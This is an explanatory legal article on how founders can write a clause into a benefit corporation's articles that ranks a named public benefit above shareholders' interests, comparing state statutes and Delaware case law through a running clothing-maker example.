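# Giving a named public benefit priority in a benefit corporation's articles of incorporation

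## What a benefit corporation is, and why naming a benefit does not put it first

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose founding document commits it to some public good, under a state law that widens its directors' duties to match. It has shareholders, can pay them dividends, and follows its state's ordinary company law except where the benefit corporation statute adds something. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia and the crowdfunding site Kickstarter are both benefit corporations. OpenAI and Anthropic use Delaware's version, the public benefit corporation (PBC).

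Directors of a benefit corporation may spend shareholders' money on the public good. Most of the statutes don't specify how much they should spend, or whether the public good or shareholders' interests should come first when the two conflict. Founders who want the public good to come first have to write that into the articles of incorporation.

### Whom the directors of an ordinary company serve

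Founders create a company by filing articles of incorporation with a state official, usually the secretary of state. Delaware calls this document the certificate of incorporation, and both are often called the charter. States once required the articles to name a particular line of business, and anything the company did outside it was open to legal challenge. Joo (2025) points out in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility* that most states now accept a catch-all sentence allowing any lawful business. An ordinary company's articles therefore give little idea of what the company is for, so lawyers look to its directors' duties instead.

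Directors oversee the company on the shareholders' behalf and owe the company fiduciary duties. *Providing Clarity for Standard of Conduct for Directors Within Benefit Corporations* (Thorelli, 2017) lists the usual duties. The duty of loyalty requires directors to pursue the company's best interests rather than their own. The duty of care requires them to use ordinary prudence and good business judgment. Good faith sometimes appears as a third duty and sometimes as part of the other two.

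In Delaware, the "best interests" of a traditional company mean its shareholders' long-term financial gain. In July 2026, Cook (2026), a judge of the state's Court of Chancery, restated in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* that directors of such a company must seek to maximize its value for stockholders and may attend to other groups only as a means to that end. A board can therefore raise wages because contented staff are good for business, but not simply because the staff deserve more. The Michigan Supreme Court took a similar view in 1919, when it held in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* that a business exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders".

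Courts enforce this duty very lightly. When someone sues over an ordinary business decision, judges apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that informed directors with no personal stake acted in good faith. A plaintiff who alleges carelessness must show gross negligence, which in company law comes close to recklessness. Joo recounts a 1991 case in which shareholders of Occidental Petroleum sued over the company's plan to spend $50 million on a museum for the private art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. The Delaware Supreme Court let the plan stand without requiring proof that shareholders would gain from it.

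Joo concludes that company law contains no enforceable duty to enrich shareholders. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, disagrees, and they read *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) differently. In that case, the founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist had set up a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, partly to protect a service that carried most advertisements for free. The Court of Chancery struck the defence down and added that a company is "not an appropriate vehicle for purely philanthropic ends". Strine treats that remark as part of the ruling, while Joo considers it an aside and says the founders lost because they had openly disowned any interest in making money.

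The two positions differ little in practice. Directors run almost no risk when they can give some business reason for a generous decision, but they run a real risk if they announce that the public comes before the shareholders. A company that ranks a public benefit first in writing is making that announcement.

Directors also have less discretion when they sell control of the company. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware decision, the board of an ordinary company must then seek the best price reasonably available, and the court asks whether the board acted reasonably instead of presuming that it did.

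### How the new form arose

Legislators had loosened the rule before. Pennsylvania passed the first "constituency statute" in 1983. These laws let directors of ordinary companies consider how a decision affects employees, suppliers, customers and local communities. Many states passed them during the takeover wave of the 1980s to help local companies resist hostile buyers. By Thorelli's count, 41 states had one by 2017, but Delaware did not.

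Social entrepreneurs wanted something firmer. A 2014 Cato Institute article reports that their advocates pointed to the forced sale of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and to company lawyers' warnings about shareholder suits. The article also cites a sceptic, Mark Underberg, a retired corporate lawyer who knew of no court decision that had held directors liable for a routine business choice because they considered people other than shareholders. The sceptics seem to have been right about everyday decisions, but the fear of liability was better founded for the sale of a company, where *Revlon* applied.

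B Lab, a nonprofit that promotes business as a way of solving social problems, drafted model legislation and lobbied states to adopt it. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010. California later passed its own, and Patagonia became a benefit corporation there in 2012. By early 2018, 34 states had some version of the law and there were roughly 5,000 benefit corporations, according to O'Reilly and Aquino-Hagedorn's *Benefit Corporations* (2018). In 2013, Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC), which differs from B Lab's model in several respects that matter here. Nearly two dozen PBCs now trade on public markets or plan to soon, according to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), by the law firm Weil.

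B Lab also runs a private certification scheme, which people often confuse with the benefit corporation. A "Certified B Corporation", or B Corp, is a business that has passed B Lab's assessment of its social and environmental performance and pays a yearly fee. When Joo described the scheme in 2025, a company needed 80 points out of 200, with no minimum in any category, and had to renew every three years. Nestlé's coffee subsidiary Nespresso qualified in 2022, despite criticism of its disposable pods and its coffee farmers' incomes. Businesses of any legal form can apply, and benefit corporations do not have to. Certification alone does not change directors' legal duties, as O'Reilly and Aquino-Hagedorn stress, so a founder who wants to change those duties needs the benefit corporation form.

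### General and specific benefits

Under B Lab's model, every benefit corporation must pursue a *general public benefit*, meaning a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole. The company measures its performance against a standard set by an outside body. It may also name one or more *specific public benefits* in its articles. The model's examples include improving human health, preserving the environment, promoting the arts or sciences, and supplying poorer communities with useful products.

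Delaware has no general benefit of this kind. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name at least one specific benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on some group or interest other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The company must also operate in "a responsible and sustainable manner".

Naming a specific benefit adds it to what directors must consider, but does not give it priority. California follows the model, and under its Corporations Code a company with a specific benefit expressly still owes the general one in full. Thorelli suggests that judges might favour the specific benefit anyway, because courts often let a specific term control a general one when they interpret a statute, though she knew of no case on the point. Even then, the specific benefit would take priority only over the general one.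 This would not resolve the conflict that worries most founders, which is between the benefit and the shareholders' money.

### Four instructions to a director

A single decision can show the difference between naming a benefit and ranking it. Suppose a clothing maker's articles include the purpose of reducing river pollution from textile dyes. Its usual dye costs $1 a shirt, and a cleaner dye of the same quality costs $1.50. The company makes two million shirts a year, so switching would cut its annual profit from $5 million to $4 million. Customers cannot see any difference and will not pay extra. Whether the board should switch depends on which of four instructions its directors work under.

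The weakest wording is *may consider*, the language of the constituency statutes. It lets the board consider the rivers and buy the cleaner dye, but the board can also buy the cheap dye without considering them, and nobody has grounds for complaint. Joo cites an empirical study suggesting that companies in states with these statutes moved away from shareholders' concerns without giving other groups any more attention, so the permission may simply give managers more freedom.

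Under *must consider*, the rule in B Lab's model, directors have to consider how an action would affect a list of interests. The D.C. Council's *Standard of conduct for directors* is typical. It says directors "shall consider" the effects on shareholders, the workforce of the company and its suppliers, customers, the community, and other listed interests. The clothing maker's directors would need to look at the pollution figures as well as the cost, but they could still order the cheap dye. One commentator whom Thorelli quotes believes that directors could "completely disregard" a factor once they had considered it. Thorelli nonetheless prefers this wording to Delaware's, because a board can at least tell whether it has complied. However, complying may involve little more than recording in the minutes that the board considered each factor.

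Delaware requires the directors of a PBC to manage it in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the certificate. This is probably stricter, since a board that gives an interest no weight can hardly claim to have balanced it. But the statute doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets. The clothing maker could switch to the cleaner dye for half its range, phase it in over three years, or keep the cheap dye and pay for better wastewater treatment. It could probably also decide that $1 million is too much to spend this year, provided it had seriously considered the effect on the rivers.

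A court would probably not correct any of these choices. In Delaware, a balancing decision satisfies directors' fiduciary duties if the directors are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, the lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026) call this a statutory business judgment rule.

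In *Drakes Landing* (2026), Cook restated the ordinary duty and applied it to MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors accepted $20 million from two existing lenders on terms that could raise the lenders' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. If MPower had not been a PBC, its directors would have had a duty under *Revlon* to get the best price. Cook held that a PBC's directors have no such duty, because pursuing price alone is inconsistent with balancing the three interests, and he dismissed the claim. The stockholders had challenged only the search for a better deal, which concerned one of those interests, and had pleaded no facts about how the committee handled the other two.

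The ruling firmly protects PBC directors who accept less money to serve a mission. It would also protect informed, disinterested directors who compromised the mission to make more money, and founders can expect the pressure to be in that direction. Thorelli predicts that directors without clear guidance will side with shareholders, who elect them and are almost the only people who can sue them. Anthropic's directors work under this duty to balance.

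The fourth instruction is *must put first*. Here the articles contain a priority clause, which ranks the named benefit above other interests. If the clause covers purchasing, the clothing maker's board should buy the cleaner dye and let profit fall to $4 million. The directors still consider the cost and may look for a cheaper supplier of the same dye, but the $1 million is no longer enough reason to keep polluting the river. A clause can be narrower. OpenAI's charter, for example, puts its mission first only in decisions about safety and security.

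Thorelli found no statute that ranked the interests itself, and wanted legislatures to make this fourth instruction compulsory for every benefit corporation. Statutes more usually leave the choice to the company. Under Vermont's statute, directors need not give priority to anyone's interests unless the articles state an intention to give priority to the company's public benefit purposes. If the articles name a benefit without stating that intention, directors must consider the benefit but need not put it first.

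### What a company has to do to get the fourth instruction

Choosing the benefit corporation form and naming a benefit are not enough to put that benefit first. A company that wants to do so has to take five steps, roughly in this order.

1. Choose a state whose law gives effect to a ranking. In the Maine Legislature's *Standard of Conduct for Directors*, directors may give priority to an interest "according to the benefit corporation's articles of incorporation". Delaware's statute has no equivalent sentence. A company that already exists can convert by amending its articles, which under B Lab's model takes at least a two-thirds vote.
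2. Name the benefit precisely enough that a director can tell which of two options serves it better. "Reducing river pollution from textile dyes" passes that test, and "helping the planet" does not.
3. Write the priority clause itself, stating which interest comes first, over which others, and in which decisions.
4. Make sure that directors keep a record of how they applied the clause, and that someone has the legal right to sue if they ignore it. The people who live along the river have no such right under B Lab's model unless the articles or bylaws grant it.
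5. Protect the clause from later shareholders. A California benefit corporation can delete a specific benefit from its articles by the same supermajority vote that governs its status, and a ranking attached to that benefit would lose its object.

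## Choosing the law: which statutes let the articles set a priority

A company can incorporate in any American state, wherever it does business, and the law of the state where it incorporates governs its directors' duties. A clothing maker in Oregon, for example, can incorporate in Minnesota. Founders who want a public benefit to come first can therefore look for a state whose statute recognises a priority set in the articles.

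Murray (2014), in *Social Enterprise Innovation*, reports that most states based their benefit corporation statutes on B Lab's model legislation, which the lawyer Bill Clark drafted. According to Clark and Babson (2012), in *How Benefit Corporations Are Redefining the Purpose of Business Corporations*, Clark had drafted every benefit corporation bill passed or introduced in any state by then. Some legislatures copied the model's one sentence about priority, while others reworded or omitted it, and a founder's choice of state depends largely on which they did.

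### The model's rules on purpose and priority

Illinois followed the model closely, so the Illinois General Assembly's *Benefit Corporation Act* is a good guide to its wording.

Section 201(a) of the model gives every benefit corporation the purpose of creating general public benefit, in addition to its ordinary business. Founders do not have to write the public benefit purpose into the articles. It applies once the articles state that the company is a benefit corporation.

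Section 201(b) lets the articles add one or more specific public benefits. Naming one "does not limit the obligation" to create general public benefit. If the clothing maker names reducing river pollution, it is still accountable for its warehouses and its treatment of staff. The Act also declares that creating either kind of benefit is in the company's best interests. Because directors must act in those interests, a shareholder cannot easily argue that spending money on the rivers is disloyal in itself.

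Section 301(a) requires directors to consider seven matters when making decisions: the shareholders, the workforce, the customers, the community, the environment, the company's own short-term and long-term interests, and its ability to accomplish its public benefits. The named benefit appears only in the last item, alongside the general benefit. Directors may also consider anything else they think relevant.

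Under section 301(a)(3), directors "need not give priority" to the interests of one listed person or group over those of another, unless the company's articles declare an "intention to give priority" to certain interests. Those interests must relate to the company's general benefit or to a specific benefit that its articles identify.

Without such a statement, directors have no ranking to follow, but the sentence does not stop them from making their own. They can consider all seven matters and side with the shareholders every time. That default fits the drafter's account of the benefit corporation. Clark and Babson describe it as a business that aims to make a profit for its shareholders responsibly, which limits how the company earns its money without placing the benefit above profit.

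### Whether a stated intention binds directors

The sentence specifies when directors have no duty to rank interests. It is less clear whether directors must give priority to the chosen interests, or are only allowed to, when the articles do state an intention.

In ordinary English, "you need not pay unless you have signed" means that people who have signed must pay. On that reading, stating an intention to give priority in the articles creates a duty to give it. The Massachusetts wording supports this reading. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Board of directors, committees and individual directors*, directors "shall not be required" to give priority unless the articles state the intention, which suggests that they are required to when the articles do. Impact Terms, a website with sample contract language for investors and founders, warns that ranking one purpose above others may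 limit the board's discretion. That warning would make little sense if directors could ignore the ranking.

The permissive reading has some support too. The model never uses the words "shall give priority", and "intention" is a weak word for an order. Thorelli says the model and most state laws *allow* directors to favour particular groups if the articles provide for it. Maine's wording, under which directors "may give priority" according to the articles, is openly permissive. It dates back to the bill that proposed the state's law, the Maine Legislature's *An Act Concerning the Establishment of Benefit Corporations*.

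The binding reading is the better one for states that use the model's wording. Directors there can already favour any interest, because "need not" does not forbid it. If a stated intention only gave them permission to do so, it would add nothing, and courts try not to read a legislature's words as pointless. That argument is weaker in Maine, where the verb is "may", although a court could still hold that directors who act "according to" the articles must follow a priority stated there.

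In 2017, Thorelli knew of no court decision on the duties of benefit corporation directors, so a careful founder would avoid depending on either reading. The articles can state the intention in the statute's own words, which brings the company within the exception, and then add that directors "shall" follow the ranking. The sample clause from Impact Terms states "the Company's intention to give priority" to a chosen purpose but doesn't instruct the directors to follow it.

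### Which interests a clause can put first

Shareholders are one of the groups listed in the model legislation, so a clause can rank other interests above theirs. This is the main reason the provision matters to founders. A clause that puts shareholders first looks much harder to write, because the favoured interests must relate to a public benefit, and a larger dividend normally does not.

A second difficulty is that the model's sentence compares the interests of a "person or group". That phrase describes people who live beside a river, but not the river itself or the company's ability to accomplish its benefit. A court probably would not invalidate a clause on this ground, since the same sentence also mentions interests related to the benefit purposes. The New Hampshire General Court's *Corporations, Associations, and Proprietors of Common Lands* avoids the problem by referring to any "interest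 or factor", which plainly covers the environment. In a state with the narrower wording, the clothing maker could protect itself by naming both the rivers and the people who depend on them.

The specific benefit can also conflict with the general one. Suppose the cleaner dye comes from a plant that burns coal, so buying it helps the rivers but adds to carbon emissions. The articles may give priority to interests related to either the general benefit or a specific one, so a company can put the rivers first in its articles. The board should then buy the cleaner dye despite the emissions.

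Even with the priority clause, the company must still create general public benefit under section 201(b). The most natural way to reconcile the two provisions is to let the ranking decide a particular choice between dyes and treat general public benefit as a minimum for the whole business. If coal-fired dye made the company's overall impact negative, the priority clause would not excuse the company. The founders also could not use the articles to remove the general duty, because in Illinois the articles may not "relax, be inconsistent with, or supersede" the Act.

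Thorelli suggests that the specific benefit might come first even without a clause, relying on papers by Murray and the lawyer J. William Callison, and on *Clifford F. MacEvoy Co. v. United States*, a 1944 US Supreme Court decision that let specific terms in a statute control general ones. The argument is somewhat persuasive when the articles of incorporation name a benefit but don't rank it, since the founders presumably named it for a reason.

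But the rule from *MacEvoy* helps courts when two provisions of a statute conflict and nothing else settles the matter. Section 201(b) directly addresses how the two benefits relate, and it preserves the general one. The specific benefit also comes from the company's articles, which rank below the statute. The argument is weaker still in California, where the general benefit "may be a limitation on" any specific purpose, according to the Corporations Code as republished on the website Public.Law. A court might use the rule to break a tie, but the rule is a poor substitute for a written ranking.

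### How the states compare

The table compares the main options outside Delaware.

| State and form | Must the company pursue general benefit? | What the statute does about priority |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, New Mexico and Massachusetts | Yes | Articles may state an intention to put interests related to either kind of benefit first |
| New York | Yes | Same option, but only for interests related to a specific benefit |
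| Maine | Yes | Directors "may" give priority according to the articles |
| California benefit corporation | Yes, and this duty may limit the specific purpose | Naming a specific benefit does not reduce the general duty |
| Maryland | Yes | No wording on priority |
| Hawaii | Yes | No wording on priority; directors must consider only shareholders and the public benefits |
| Minnesota specific benefit corporation | No | Bars regular priority for shareholders' money; articles may give priority to another interest |
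| Colorado | No | Directors must balance three interests, as in Delaware |
| California and Washington social purpose corporations | No | The statute does not rank the purpose above profit |

One section of New Mexico's law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, lets the articles set a priority but forbids them to "limit, conflict with or supersede" the section itself. A clause that ranks the named benefit above shareholders' interests should be safe, because the section allows such a priority. A clause requiring directors to stop considering the workforce would conflict with the section.

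New York's provision is narrower because, under Public.Law's *N.Y. Business Corporation Law Section 1707*, the company can give priority only to interests related to a specific benefit, which founders must name in the certificate of incorporation. It is also looser because, read literally, it would let the company state its intention to give priority somewhere else, such as in its bylaws. The certificate is still the better place for the ranking, because investors will see it there and nobody can dispute its status.

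Thorelli cites Maryland as an example of a state whose law has no priority wording. In 2016, the state's list of factors directors must consider also did not include the company's ability to accomplish its public benefits as a separate item. A founder could still write a ranking into a Maryland company's articles, but directors who followed it could not cite any wording in the statute that provides for one.

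Hawaii calls its version a "sustainable business corporation". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Sustainable Business Corporations* (2011) requires directors to consider only how an action affects the shareholders and the accomplishment of the company's general and specific benefits. (Thorelli mentions only the specific benefit, but the statute covers both.) Employees, customers and the environment move to a list of matters that directors may consider. The shorter mandatory list makes a conflict between money and mission easier to see, but it gives directors no rule for resolving it.

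Hawaii also has an unusual rule for companies that name one particular benefit: using their patents to create good jobs, uphold fair labour standards and protect the environment. Such a company normally cannot delete the benefit or give up its benefit corporation status. However, it loses that status if its "benefit director", an independent board member who reports on the company's conduct each year, concludes that it has failed to pursue the benefit. Directors can therefore escape the commitment by neglecting it until the benefit director reports the failure.

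### Minnesota's separate form for a specific benefit

Minnesota offers two kinds of public benefit corporation. A general benefit corporation works much like the model. A specific benefit corporation pursues only the benefits named in its articles and has no duty to create general benefit. Its directors must consider shareholders' financial interests and the company's ability to pursue the named benefit, and they may consider other groups. Thorelli found that 36 of the 55 companies that had formed or converted under the law by 2015 had chosen the specific form.

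The *Minnesota Public Benefit Corporation Act* (2014) bars a director of either kind of public benefit corporation from giving "regular, presumptive, or permanent priority" to shareholders' financial interests. It also bars giving such priority to any other interest "unless the articles identify the interest or consideration as having priority". Because the exception follows only the second ban, a Minnesota company's articles can give priority to its named benefit but not to shareholders' financial interests.

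Of these states, Minnesota comes closest to ranking the interests itself. Under the model, a board could favour shareholders in every decision and still comply if it had considered everyone else. A Minnesota board could not regularly favour shareholders, even if the articles contained no priority clause. It could still choose the cheap dye in a bad year, because the ban covers only regular, presumptive or permanent priority.

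When the articles give the rivers priority, the exception lifts the ban on favouring them but does not require directors to favour them. A Minnesota clause therefore needs the word "shall", just as an Illinois clause does.

Minnesota also narrowed the range of conduct whose effects directors must consider. The model covers any "action or inaction". Thorelli objects that this could make directors answer for not considering options that nobody had suggested. In Thorelli's example, a factory leaks toxic waste into a river, and its directors reject a filtration system as too expensive. Under the model, they might also have to consider the effects of failing to divert the waste into a well or build an earth bank, though neither idea had come up. Minnesota's law covers only "proposed, contemplated, or actual conduct". This is easier to apply, but it also lets a board avoid applying a ranking by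 never looking into the alternative, such as the cost of a cleaner dye.

### Social purpose corporations

California and Washington each have another form, the social purpose corporation. Thorelli reports that neither state requires these corporations to pursue a general public benefit, so founders can commit the company to a single cause without taking on a duty to society as a whole. California founders who don't want the general duty to limit their specific purpose can choose this form.

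A narrower purpose removes the conflict between the rivers and the coal plant's emissions, but not the one between the rivers and the $1 million. The founders would still need a clause to settle the second conflict, as they would in a benefit corporation.

### The United Kingdom and France

British law lets an ordinary company change what its directors must work towards. Section 172(1) of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, who are usually its shareholders, while having regard to employees, the community, the environment and other matters. To the extent that the company's purposes include something other than its members' benefit, section 172(2) requires directors to work to achieve those purposes instead. The clothing maker's articles could make cleaner rivers the company's purpose, and its directors' main duty would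 then be to achieve that purpose.

The British rule is simplest to apply when the company's only purpose is the public one. If the company exists both to clean rivers and to enrich its members, section 172(2) does not rank the two purposes, so the articles still have to rank them.

France created the *société à mission*, or company with a mission, in 2019. To use the label, a company must state its reason for being and its social and environmental objectives in its articles. A mission committee, separate from the board, follows the company's progress, and an independent body checks whether it is meeting the objectives. If it is not, a court can order it to stop using the label. French law requires more checking of the mission than most American statutes do, but it does not place the mission above profit, so a founder who wants that ranking would have to write it into the articles.

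### What speaks for each choice

Minnesota's specific benefit corporation has the most to offer founders with one clear mission. Its statute recognises a ranking, forbids directors to put shareholders first as a matter of course, and does not add a general duty that could compete with the mission. The form also has practical drawbacks. The company's name must include "specific benefit corporation" or "SBC". If an existing company converts, shareholders who object can demand that it buy them out at fair value. The secretary of state must revoke the company's status if it fails to file its annual benefit report before April 1, though the company can regain it by filing within 30 days and paying $500.

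Illinois, New Mexico and Massachusetts suit founders who want one benefit to come first but also want the company to behave well in general. Thorelli sees the general duty mainly as a distraction. A company that exists to deliver organic food to children would have to consider its trucks' emissions and its drivers' convenience when planning routes. Thorelli also worries that a duty to benefit everyone makes it easy for directors to find some public reason for a selfish decision. These are fair criticisms of a general duty on its own, but a priority clause answers much of the first because directors know which interest comes first. The general duty then discourages them from helping the rivers by doing worse damage elsewhere.

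Among these three states, Massachusetts has slightly more demanding language, since directors must use "sound and reasonable judgment" when they consider the listed interests. Its rule on removing a specific benefit is less helpful to founders. The Massachusetts General Court's *General public benefit; specific public benefit* forbids a removal that would significantly diminish the company's general benefit, but does not protect the specific benefit for its own sake.

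New York is a reasonable choice for founders who have already settled on a specific benefit. It also lets the certificate or bylaws give directors a fiduciary duty to the people the benefit is meant to help, which Illinois and Massachusetts do not offer. Maine's permissive wording makes it a weaker choice, and Maryland and Hawaii do not expressly support a ranking. Hawaii's law has no general ban on articles that depart from it, so a priority clause would face one fewer obstacle there than in Illinois.

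Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 7-101-506* gives Colorado directors the same duty to balance three interests that Delaware directors have. According to Thorelli, the group that drafted the law thought a specific benefit was more likely than a general one to achieve what shareholders wanted. Thorelli adds that shareholders could write articles that give some interests more weight than others. That is plausible, but a Colorado court would have more to decide than an Illinois court would with the same clause, because it would have to determine whether directors who follow a fixed ranking are still balancing.

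Delaware founders face the same problem. Murray calls the state "the recognized pacesetter in U.S. corporate law", and its judges have begun to explain what a PBC's directors must do, as Cook did in *Drakes Landing*. A founder who incorporates there gets the benefit of the judges' experience but gives up the model legislation's sentence on priority.

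## Delaware: can a charter override the duty to balance?

Delaware requires a PBC's directors to balance three interests, and no reported decision appears to have settled whether a charter can require them to put one of those interests first. A clause that ranks the interests for a defined set of decisions would probably survive a challenge. A clause that forbids directors to consider the stockholders' financial interests at all would be less likely to survive. OpenAI's clause forbids this, but only for decisions about safety and security.

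### The text of the statute

Sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code govern PBCs. Section 362(a) requires the company to name at least one specific benefit in the part of its certificate that states its business or purpose. It also defines a PBC as a company that must be managed to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and the named benefit. Section 365(a) places the same balancing duty on the board. A priority clause must therefore be consistent with both the definition of a PBC and the duties of its directors.

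Section 365(b) protects the balancing decisions of informed, disinterested directors through a lenient test. Under the same section, directors owe no duty to the people the named benefit is meant to help.

Section 365(c) reduces directors' personal risk. If directors without a conflict of interest fail to balance, the failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the purposes of damages and indemnification, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". This matters because section 102(b)(7) lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. In 2016, a PBC had to write the protection for balancing decisions into its charter, but it now applies by default.

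None of these sections contains an equivalent of the model legislation's sentence on priority. That sentence qualifies a duty to consider a long list of people and groups. Delaware chose a different duty, so the drafters may have left the sentence out simply because they had dropped the list. The omission could also be a refusal to adopt the sentence, since the drafters knew about the model before they wrote their own version. Alexander (2016) recounts in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* how B Lab approached the committee of Delaware lawyers that recommends changes to the state's company law. Alexander chaired that committee, helped to draft the PBC statute and later became B Lab's head of legal policy.

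### What the general law lets a charter do

Under section 361, a PBC is subject "in all respects" to Delaware's general company law, except where the PBC sections impose "additional or different requirements". Founders can therefore start from the general rules on what a charter may contain.

Section 102(b)(1) is the broadest of these. It allows any provision for managing the business or for "creating, defining, limiting and regulating" the powers of the company, its directors and its stockholders. A priority clause easily fits that description because it limits the choices directors may make. But the provision must not be "contrary to the laws of this State", and most of the dispute is about those words.

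OpenAI cites section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, for its clause. The section puts the board in charge of the company unless the chapter or the company's charter provides otherwise. If the charter does, the powers *and duties* that the chapter gives the board are exercised or performed "to such extent and by such person or persons" as the charter provides. The PBC sections are in the same chapter, so section 141(a), read literally, lets a charter set how far the board must perform the duty to balance.

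The literal reading may be too broad. Ernest Folk, the law professor whose study shaped Delaware's 1967 revision of its company law, explained the second sentence of section 141(a) as a rule about giving management to someone other than the board. The directors' duties, including their fiduciary duties, then pass to whoever receives the power. On that view, a charter can transfer the duty to balance to someone else but cannot reduce it. OpenAI's clause leaves the board in charge and changes what the board may consider, so the clause depends on the literal reading.

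Founders can also argue that a ranking does not conflict with the duty to balance, because balancing does not require equal weights. A parent who balances work and family can still decide that a sick child always comes before a meeting. Section 365(a) names the three interests but does not set their weights, and section 365(b) protects almost any weights that a board chooses. If the clothing maker's directors could lawfully favour the rivers every time they bought dye, stockholders could arguably agree to the same policy in advance.

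### Which statutory rules a charter can change

The leading discussion of the general provisions comes from Jones Apparel's attempt to take over Maxwell Shoe. In February 2004, Jones offered $20 a share, and Maxwell's board turned the offer down. Jones then prepared to remove the board by collecting written consents from Maxwell's stockholders. The dispute was about the record date, which determines which stockholders may give consent. Under Maxwell's charter, the record date was the day the first signed consent reached the company. The board instead chose March 25, before any consent had arrived, relying on a section of Delaware law that lets boards set the date.

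Maxwell's lawyers argued that the charter could not remove a power the statute gave the board. They pointed out that 48 provisions of Delaware's company law expressly refer to variation by charter, often with the words "unless otherwise provided in the certificate of incorporation", but that the section on record dates does not.

In *Jones Apparel Group, Inc. v. Maxwell Shoe Company, Inc*, Strine (2004), then a judge of the Court of Chancery, rejected that argument and upheld the charter. He reasoned that section 102(b)(1) would be useless if it worked only where another section already gave permission. He also rejected the narrow reading of section 141(a), concluding that a charter can withdraw a power from the board without giving it to anyone else.

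This helps founders, because it means the missing sentence on priority does not by itself invalidate a priority clause. The court would instead apply a test that Strine took from *Sterling v. Mayflower Hotel Corp.*, a 1952 Delaware Supreme Court decision. It would first interpret the statute in the usual way to see whether the clause violates it. If the answer was still unclear, the court would look at the policies behind the statute and the earlier cases, and would strike the clause down only if it violated a mandatory rule.

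Delaware judges have held that a charter cannot override some rules. In *Loew's Theatres* (1968), the Court of Chancery struck down a charter term that let only holders of 25% of the stock inspect the company's records. In *Rohe v. Reliance Training Network* (2000), it struck down terms that abolished annual meetings and gave all directors concurrent three-year terms. By contrast, in *Stroud v. Grace* (1990), it accepted a term that required a 75% stockholder vote before the board could issue shares, although the section on issuing shares did not mention an exception.

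The terms that failed had taken away protections that let stockholders watch or replace the people running their company, while the terms that survived had mostly restricted the board. A priority clause restricts the board's choices, but it also weakens a stockholder protection, the claim to have their financial interests count. Strine warned that harder cases would come, and left open whether a charter could take away a board's power to approve a merger.

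*Jones Apparel* also concerned a power that the board could choose whether to use, whereas section 365(a) uses the word "shall" to impose a duty. A court could reasonably treat a duty as harder to vary than a power.

The Delaware Supreme Court has since read section 102(b)(1) broadly too. In *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), it upheld charter terms requiring stockholders to bring claims under the Securities Act of 1933 in federal court. Because the plaintiff challenged the terms in general, before any dispute in which they applied, the court needed to find only that they could operate lawfully in some circumstances. A priority clause might survive a similar challenge, because in many cases the clothing maker's clause would lead its board to a decision that ordinary balancing would also have allowed.

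### What the *Moelis* litigation adds

In 2014, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement that gave its founder control over many of the board's decisions. The Court of Chancery struck down several of the agreement's terms in 2024. As Potter Anderson's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* explains, the terms restricted the board too much for an agreement outside the charter.

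The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2026 without ruling on whether the terms were valid, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026). It held that the stockholder had sued too late, nine years after the agreement. According to Reed Smith's *Moelis reversed stockholders agreement adopted in violation of DGCL was voidable*, the company could have achieved the same aims lawfully, for example by amending its charter. The terms were therefore at most voidable, which made delay a defence.

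That reasoning supports putting a ranking in the charter, where Delaware law is most permissive about restrictions on the board, but it does not show that every charter restriction is lawful. The agreement limited the board's powers in an ordinary company, and the judges had no reason to consider the duty to balance.

A side agreement with investors would not avoid the problem either. Seidel, Kernisky and Molinoff (2026) note in *Staring into the Void(able)* that the legislature had already softened the 2024 ruling by enacting section 122(18). That section lets companies make such agreements with stockholders, but a term is unenforceable if it would break Delaware law were it in the charter.

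The appeal also affects how long stockholders can challenge a doubtful clause. In *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain that an act is void if the company had no lawful means of reaching its goal, and that neither a later vote nor the passage of time can save it. If a court decided that no PBC may rank its interests in any document, the clothing maker's clause would be void, and a stockholder could challenge it ten years after the company had built its business around it. If the clause had merely used the wrong wording for a lawful aim, a stockholder who waited that long would probably lose.

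Judges are still working out these consequences. In June 2026, the Court of Chancery issued a decision of more than 100 pages, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance*, much of it about the difference between void and voidable acts, according to LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026).

### The case against a priority clause

Section 361 is the biggest obstacle for founders who want a charter to override the duty to balance. It applies the general corporation law to PBCs, but where the PBC sections impose a different requirement, "such requirements shall apply". The duty to balance is such a requirement, since directors of an ordinary company have no equivalent duty. A critic can therefore argue that sections 102(b)(1) and 141(a) cannot be used to displace it.

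Founders can answer that under section 361, the general corporate rules give way only "to the extent" of the different requirement. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance three interests but doesn't set their weights, so a charter that sets them adds to the rule without contradicting it. This answer is persuasive for a clause that gives some weight to all three interests, but not for one that removes an interest from the balance.

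The PBC sections also expressly allow a charter to make some specific choices. Under section 365(c), it can make a failure to balance count as disloyalty. Under section 366(c), it can require the company to report on its public benefit more often than every two years, to publish the report, or to use an outside standard. Ranking the interests is a much bigger change than publishing a report, so a court might expect the legislature to have mentioned ranking if it meant to allow it.

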